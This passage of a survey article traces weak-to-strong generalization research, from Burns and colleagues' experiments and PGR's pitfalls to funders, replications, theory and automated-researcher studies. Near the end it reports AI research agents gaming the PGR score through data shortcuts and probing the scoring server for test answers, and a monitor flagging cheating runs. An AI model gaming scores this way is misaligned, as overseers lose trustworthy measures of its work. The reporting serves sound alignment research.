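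In bootstrapping, the smallest model doesn't supervise the largest directly. It labels data for a slightly larger model, which then labels new data for a larger one still. On chess, where PGR was high only between models of similar size, Burns and colleagues put two intermediate models between the weakest and the strongest. Accuracy kept rising with the size of the final student, whereas it had leveled off under naive finetuning. Bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modeling.

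Burns and his coauthors tried generative finetuning for reward modeling. Before the student saw any weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, including the bad responses, without telling it which responses people had preferred. This was meant to make the features that matter for judging a response more prominent in the model. Because the extra training also improved models trained on ground truth, they gave the ceiling model the same training, and still found that PGR rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points. However, some of the responses may have come from people or stronger models, so the text itself could have helped the student in ways a weak supervisor couldn't.

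Finetuning a model on weak labels can make the correct answers easier to read from its activations, even though some of the labels are wrong. On some of the language tasks, a linear probe trained on the original model's activations with ground-truth labels averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for finetuning the whole model on ground truth. When the researchers finetuned the model on weak labels before training the probe on ground truth, the probe's accuracy rose to 78%. They suggested finetuning on weak labels first, then applying a method that uses a probe to look for the right direction in the activations.

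### Imitating the supervisor's mistakes

With unlimited data and perfect optimization, naive finetuning should produce an exact copy of the weak supervisor and a PGR of 0. The students in the experiments must have copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, because they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned more of the supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, but identifying that point requires ground-truth labels.

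Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, which surprised the researchers because larger models are usually better at what they are trained to do. They suspected that pretrained models have difficulty learning the errors of smaller models. That would help explain why weak-to-strong generalization works, but the results may not carry over to human supervisors, because pretraining on human writing is likely to make future models very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. It does not give them comparable practice at predicting small language models. Burns and colleagues called this disanalogy "imitation saliency" and connected it to ARC's human simulator.

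To test how much ease of imitation might matter, Burns and his coauthors made imitation trivial by adding text to every prompt that gave the weak supervisor's answer, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with naive finetuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, although the loss still helped on several tasks. This is an extreme test, because no future model will have its supervisor's answer written into the question, but it shows that the high scores depended on the supervisor being hard for the student to imitate.

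How much the student improves on its supervisor also depends on the type of errors in the labels. In another experiment, the researchers trained probes on sets of labels with the same accuracy but different kinds of errors. When the student could reproduce the errors exactly, it barely improved on the supervisor. When the errors were random, it did much better than the labels it had learned from, because the errors had no pattern to learn. A high PGR can therefore come partly from averaging out noise. Errors would be much harder to remove if the supervisor consistently fell for the same false claim.

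### Had the student already seen the answers?

The second disanalogy is pretraining leakage. During pretraining, GPT-4 very likely saw simple science questions like those in the tests, along with people's answers. The weak supervisor may only have had to draw out what GPT-4 had already learned from them. A superhuman model might have worked out its most important knowledge without seeing it in human writing, and that knowledge could be harder to draw out.

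One early reader argued that leakage explained much of the results. The reader pointed to the paper's tests of few-shot prompting, in which the model sees a few labeled examples in its prompt and isn't finetuned. If five examples recover most of the gap, the weak supervisor is hardly necessary.

The paper's results partly support this objection. On seven representative language tasks, prompting the largest models with five correctly labeled examples often worked about as well as finetuning them on ground-truth labels. For the largest students, prompting with five examples with weak labels worked at least as well as naive weak-to-strong finetuning. Finetuning with the confidence loss still generally did better, and prompting worked poorly for most smaller models. On chess, some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without finetuning.

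PGR doesn't show this, because it compares the student with the supervisor and not with the same strong model before finetuning. Suppose a strong model solves 50% of puzzles when prompted without finetuning. After finetuning on labels from a supervisor that solves 20%, it solves 40%, and the ceiling is 80%. PGR is $20/60 = 0.33$, even though the weak labels made the model worse.

An audience member at the December talk made much the same point, asking whether the student would do better if it ignored the weak labels. Burns agreed that prompting was competitive for the very largest models but thought there were strong reasons to expect it to stop working in future. Burns and colleagues said that a prompt encourages a model to produce likely human text, whereas finetuning may get it to use what it knows regardless of how it learned it. If so, leakage would inflate prompting results more than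 finetuning results. They called this a conjecture and left testing it to future work.

They also ran an experiment in which this kind of leakage was impossible. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labeled photographs for two versions of DINO, a vision model. DINO had been pretrained on images without any labels, so it had never seen AlexNet's categories and couldn't have been prompted to do the task. The researchers left DINO unchanged and trained a linear probe on its activations. Both versions clearly outperformed AlexNet, which was 56.6% accurate. The smaller one reached 60.7% with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with ground-truth labels, for a PGR of 58%. The larger one reached 64.2% and 74.9%, for a PGR of 42%.

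This is only a partial answer, since people can recognize everyday objects in photographs and the experiment provides little evidence about knowledge that no person has. The figures also show how PGR can mislead when students have different ceilings. The larger model gained 7.6 points over AlexNet and the smaller one 4.1, yet the larger model's PGR was lower. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) later varied AlexNet's training time and found that PGR fell steadily as the supervisor got further behind the student's ceiling, which is discouraging for superhuman AI, where the gap could be very large.

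### People as the weak supervisor

At the February 2024 talk, an audience member thought the plan was for developers to align a weak model first and then use it to align a stronger one. Burns said he usually thought of the weak supervisor as people, who have to communicate what they want to a model more capable than they are.

Burns described the goal as making the model honest, which CCS had pursued by a different method. If a model is lying, it should know that it is lying, and people only need to get it to say so. A model that reliably judged whether statements were true or code was safe could help people train or monitor other systems. He saw scalable oversight as a complement to this work, since each might help where the other falls short.

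People's labels will probably be most reliable on easy examples, but the evidence on how well models learn from easy examples alone is mixed. When Burns and colleagues finetuned models on correct solutions to only easy chess puzzles, the models improved on the test puzzles overall, but on the hardest they did about as well as models with no finetuning, or slightly worse. On the language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well.

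OpenAI's Superalignment team hoped to align the first model capable of doing alignment research and then have it work out how to align much stronger ones, so weak supervision didn't have to work for arbitrarily powerful AI. Burns and colleagues thought that aligning this first model might only require bridging a gap of about four orders of magnitude in effective computing power, less than the widest gap in their experiments. They also assumed that pretrained models would be highly intelligent but have no long-term goals, and so would not try to deceive the people training them.

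## How later work used and changed the weak-to-strong terms

### What funders asked for

Alongside the paper, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on aligning superhuman AI, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Weak-to-strong generalization came first in the list of research directions in OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, ahead of interpretability and scalable oversight. Labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000. In his talk a few days before the announcement, Burns had mentioned more than $2 million in prizes, but OpenAI dropped the prizes and moved the money into the grants.

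Not all later funders used the phrase, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did. In 2025 it launched a fund that awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. One page of the fund's research agenda, *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, lists "weak-to-strong unsupervised reward models" as a problem to work on and credits Burns and colleagues. Another page, about using the judgments of fallible people to align a model, uses the term "weak-to-strong alignment". The weak supervisors there are actual people, who may deliberate together or get help from AI models.

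Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, planned to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety in 2025. Its guide to the 21 research areas it wanted to fund, *TAIS RFP* (2025), doesn't contain the phrase "weak-to-strong". The guide covers part of the same problem under "reward hacking of human oversight", which concerns models that exploit their raters' mistakes. It cites Burns in a different area, for probes that track whether statements are true.

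Schmidt Sciences' research agenda *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) doesn't use the phrase either, but it covers almost the same question. It includes work on when weaker supervisors can train stronger systems and where this might break down, such as with larger capability gaps or misleading labels. The agenda puts this under "amplified oversight" and cites the 2023 paper in a related question about what weaker overseers can verify. The program offers grants of up to $5 million.

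Open Philanthropy gave $12 million to a grant program at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, and some of that money went to weak-to-strong research. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* lists a project at Berkeley on "using weak-to-strong generalization" to explain the decisions of superhuman systems in games like chess and Go. This use stretches the term, since explaining a strong model's decisions is a different task from training it.

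By 2025, "weak-to-strong generalization" had also become the name of a research agenda. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* defines the agenda as using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, and estimates that the equivalent of 2 to 20 full-time researchers work on it. The review's category is broader than Burns's because it includes a paper on scaling laws for scalable oversight, and Burns had described scalable oversight as a complement to weak-to-strong generalization.

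### Tests on open models

EleutherAI kept the original setup and the PGR formula, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. The researchers scored each model by the probability that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, rather than by accuracy. PGR was above zero on all 21 datasets where the models left room for improvement, so the basic effect doesn't depend on OpenAI's models.

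Improving on ordinary weak-to-strong training was much harder. The researchers first had the student relabel its own training data once it had outperformed its supervisor. They trained a fresh copy on the new labels and repeated the process, but the copies did not consistently beat the first student. The researchers also trained probes on Llama's activations and used them to answer the questions directly, to discard suspicious labels, or to replace all the labels. All three uses did worse overall than ordinary weak-to-strong training.

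Of everything EleutherAI tried, only the log-confidence loss, its version of the 2023 paper's confidence loss, showed possible signs of consistent improvement. It beat plain training on 16 of 21 datasets, but two statistical tests that account for the size of the differences gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079. This suggests that its shortfalls on the other five datasets were larger than most of its gains. EleutherAI pointed out that larger models might benefit more, as they had in the 2023 paper.

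The researchers suggested that plain training may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. Because the results varied so much between datasets, they also concluded that even if a superhuman model generalized well, its developers would need to confirm this with something more reliable than the human supervision they started with.

### Turning the effect into a theorem

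Theorists have tried to explain how a student can beat the supervisor it learns to imitate. Many of their explanations give the student some advantage, such as greater capacity, stronger regularization (a penalty that favors simpler solutions), or training that stops before it has absorbed the supervisor's errors. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that it doesn't need any of these. They define the effect as

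$$\text{W2SG} = \overline{\mathcal{R}}_T - \overline{\mathcal{R}}_S,$$

the teacher's average squared error minus the student's, and say that weak-to-strong generalization occurs when this is positive. It corresponds to the top half of the PGR formula, with errors in place of scores. There is no strong ceiling.

In their first setting, teacher and student are linear models of the same size, and both train until they fit their data exactly. The teacher learns from noisy correct labels, and the student learns from the teacher's predictions on $m$ new inputs. If each model has 1,000 coefficients and the student trains on 300 inputs, many sets of coefficients fit the predictions perfectly, and the student ends up with the set whose coefficients are smallest overall. It therefore loses some of what the teacher learned, including some errors caused by the noise. If it loses more error than useful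 signal, it beats the teacher. The student learns too little when $m is too small and also copies the teacher's errors when $m$ is too large.

Zeinalpour and Najafi worked out exactly which values of $m$ help, depending on the noise and on how unevenly the inputs vary across directions. In some cases every value below the number of coefficients helps, and in others the helpful values form two separate ranges. When the student had more features than the teacher, how much of the teacher's error it filtered out depended on the number of features or the number of inputs, whichever was smaller.

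A "strong" student in the first setting is no stronger than its teacher. The theorem is about filtering out noise, which the 2023 paper had already shown could raise a student's score. It has little bearing on whether weak labels can draw out knowledge that a student already has.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study that question directly. They model a reward as a sum of terms, one for each task, and each term depends on a single direction in the space of inputs. For each direction, pretraining has given the strong model a smaller space of $s$ dimensions that contains it. The weak model has specialized in one task and has nearly learned the right direction. Awano and Suzuki prove that a strong model trained on the weak model's transformed outputs will also learn that direction, in about $s^{3/2}$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The strong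 model draws its training inputs mostly from the smaller space, so the number of steps depends on $s$ rather than on the full number of input dimensions.

They also prove that the student keeps what it knows about other tasks if it devotes enough neurons to them. Standard finetuning can damage this knowledge when two tasks have similar directions. This doesn't show that weak labels are better than correct ones, because their version of standard finetuning also uses inputs from the whole space. The theorem shows that weak supervision can bring out a feature the student was already prepared to learn. But its bound on the student's error includes the weak model's own error, so it doesn't prove that the student beats its supervisor on the task, which is how Burns and colleagues defined weak-to-strong generalization.

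### Weak models as a warning

Many later papers have "weak-to-strong" in their titles. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites papers on "weak-to-strong reasoning" and "weak-to-strong trustworthiness". Some of the newer methods have no weak supervisor.

In *CritICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) describe their method as "inference-time weak-to-strong generalization", meaning that it works while the model is answering, without finetuning. They gave about 15,000 math questions to small models and collected the wrong solutions. GPT-4o-mini, a separate OpenAI model, wrote a critique of each one and labeled the type of mistake. A larger model from the same family as the small ones then received up to five of these critiques in its prompt before answering a new question. The idea is that small and large models in a family tend to make the same kinds of mistakes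 in similar proportions, so seeing the small models' mistakes can help the large one avoid them.

With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the better version averaged 59.2% on math benchmarks, compared with 56.3% when the prompt contained five correct examples. A majority vote over five answers scored 59.0% but required generating five times as many answers, so the method is mainly a way to save computation. It is also quite different from the 2023 setup, because the large model never trains on weak labels and the critiques come from GPT-4o-mini. Wu and colleagues also needed the correct answers to know which solutions were wrong.

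Outside alignment, the phrase can mean nearly the opposite of learning from a weak supervisor. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SWIFT*, use it for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. Such a model normally learns to predict a clean image $x_0$ from a noisy version $x_t$. He and colleagues first train a weaker model $D_{\text{weak}}$ in the usual way, then train the main model to predict

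$$x_0 + \alpha\,\big(x_0 - D_{\text{weak}}(x_t)\big).$$

If a pixel's true brightness is 0.50 and the weak model predicts 0.40, then with $\alpha = 0.4$ the main model's new target is 0.54, which is past the true value in the direction away from the weak model's error. This can help because a model with limited training time tends to fall short of its target, so a target slightly past the true value brings it closer to that value. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.4, the method improved a standard measure of image quality by 16% to 49% in all 18 configurations of one benchmark.

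The weak model in SWIFT is useful because it provides the direction in which to move, while the strong model learns from real images throughout. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the student had to infer on its own where its supervisor was wrong.

### Claude agents try to raise the score

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which used PGR as a target for automated research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways to train a strong model under a weak one. Wen had led the work on ICM, and co-authors Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike had worked on the 2023 paper.

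The main task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, much like the reward modeling task that had gone badly in 2023. The weak model was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong one was Qwen3-4B-Base. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000.

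Each agent worked in its own computing environment with no access to the correct labels. It could share findings and code with the others, and send predictions to a server that returned their PGR. The researchers gave each agent a vague starting suggestion, such as looking at the model's internals or reweighting the data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas. They still scored almost three times as high as the human baseline, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

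Wen and colleagues called the problem "weak-to-strong supervision" because they considered a wider range of methods than the 2023 paper did, "with or without leveraging generalization". For example, an agent could rely mostly on the strong model's own answers and use the weak labels only as a rough check. The change of name makes sense, because a high PGR doesn't show whether the student achieved it by generalizing from weak labels.

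One of the agents' methods used CCS, which the report calls "Contrastive Consistency Search", and reached a PGR of 0.93. Each contrast pair shows the same two responses in both orders. The method trains a CCS probe at each layer of the strong model and keeps the one with the lowest loss. It takes "true" to be whichever side of the probe matches most of the weak labels, whereas Burns and colleagues had used correct answers to decide this. It then trains the strong model mainly on examples where the probe and the weak supervisor agree.

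In a further stage, the method makes small random changes to the strong model and moves it toward those that make its predictions more confident and more consistent between the two orders. This criterion is very close to the original CCS loss, but applied to the model's answers. A model that always preferred the longer response would satisfy it just as well, so the weak labels presumably kept the model on the right task. The method also averages the results of 16 training runs, so the score can't be attributed to CCS alone.

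The agents also gamed the score. Some exploited patterns in the data that let them skip the weak supervisor, and some used the scoring server to pick out lucky results or get information about the test answers. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them. Anthropic said it detected and disqualified such entries. But even an agent that didn't cheat could submit unlimited attempts and keep what worked, so 0.97 is probably somewhat higher than the method would score on new data.

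Tests on other tasks are therefore more informative. The researchers tried the two best methods from the chat task on checking math solutions and checking code, changing only the methods' settings. The best one scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, and the code score was about twice the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on math but made the student worse on code. This method relies on the strong model's own answers before training, which were much less accurate on code.

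The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The technical report identifies this method as one with a PGR of 0.78, although Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe it as the agents' best. The test therefore doesn't show whether the best method, which had a PGR of 0.97, would have worked. The tested method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and combines this with the strong model's own prediction. On the production data, Sonnet 4's base model had only slight preferences between responses when it had to answer with a single letter, so the method had little information to use. Wen and colleagues suspected that letting the model reason first might help.

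### Safety headroom closed

In August 2026 Anthropic published a second experiment with automated researchers and a new score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 train small models to stop behaving badly in ten ways, including deception and flattering users' mistaken beliefs. For each benchmark, they calculated

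$$\text{headroom closed} = \frac{\text{trained model} - \text{untrained model}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{untrained model}}.$$

This measure resembles PGR, but its scale has different endpoints. It starts from the same model's score before training rather than the weak supervisor's score, so it is negative when training makes the model worse. It ends at a perfect score rather than the strong ceiling. Suppose training raises a model's score from 40% to 70%. The model has closed half of its headroom, which is the gap to a perfect score. If it could reach only 80% with ground-truth labels, it has closed three-quarters of the gap to that ceiling. A headroom figure of 50% is therefore not equivalent to a PGR of 0.5.

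For each kind of failure, Chen and colleagues take the geometric mean of a method's scores on three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 80% of the headroom on one benchmark and 20% on another gets 40%, and a method that makes no progress on one of the benchmarks gets zero. Anthropic says the study builds on the earlier experiment with weak teachers, but it doesn't say the new score comes from PGR, and Chen and colleagues define the score without reference to PGR. The two measures may be similar just because this is a natural way to measure progress across a gap.

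The agents' best methods closed between 26% (for flattery) and 96% (for exploiting flaws in a stated goal) of the headroom. They also beat the proposals of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each but, unlike the agents, couldn't test and revise their ideas. The study excluded the 2.4% of about 1,600 agent runs in which a monitor found cheating.

One part of the study returned to the question of a weaker AI overseeing a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 designed the training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that hadn't yet gone through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the headroom, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 acted as a researcher and could measure its progress on existing benchmarks, so it didn't have to judge answers beyond its ability. The comparison also covers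 only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, whereas the released model's training had to address many others.
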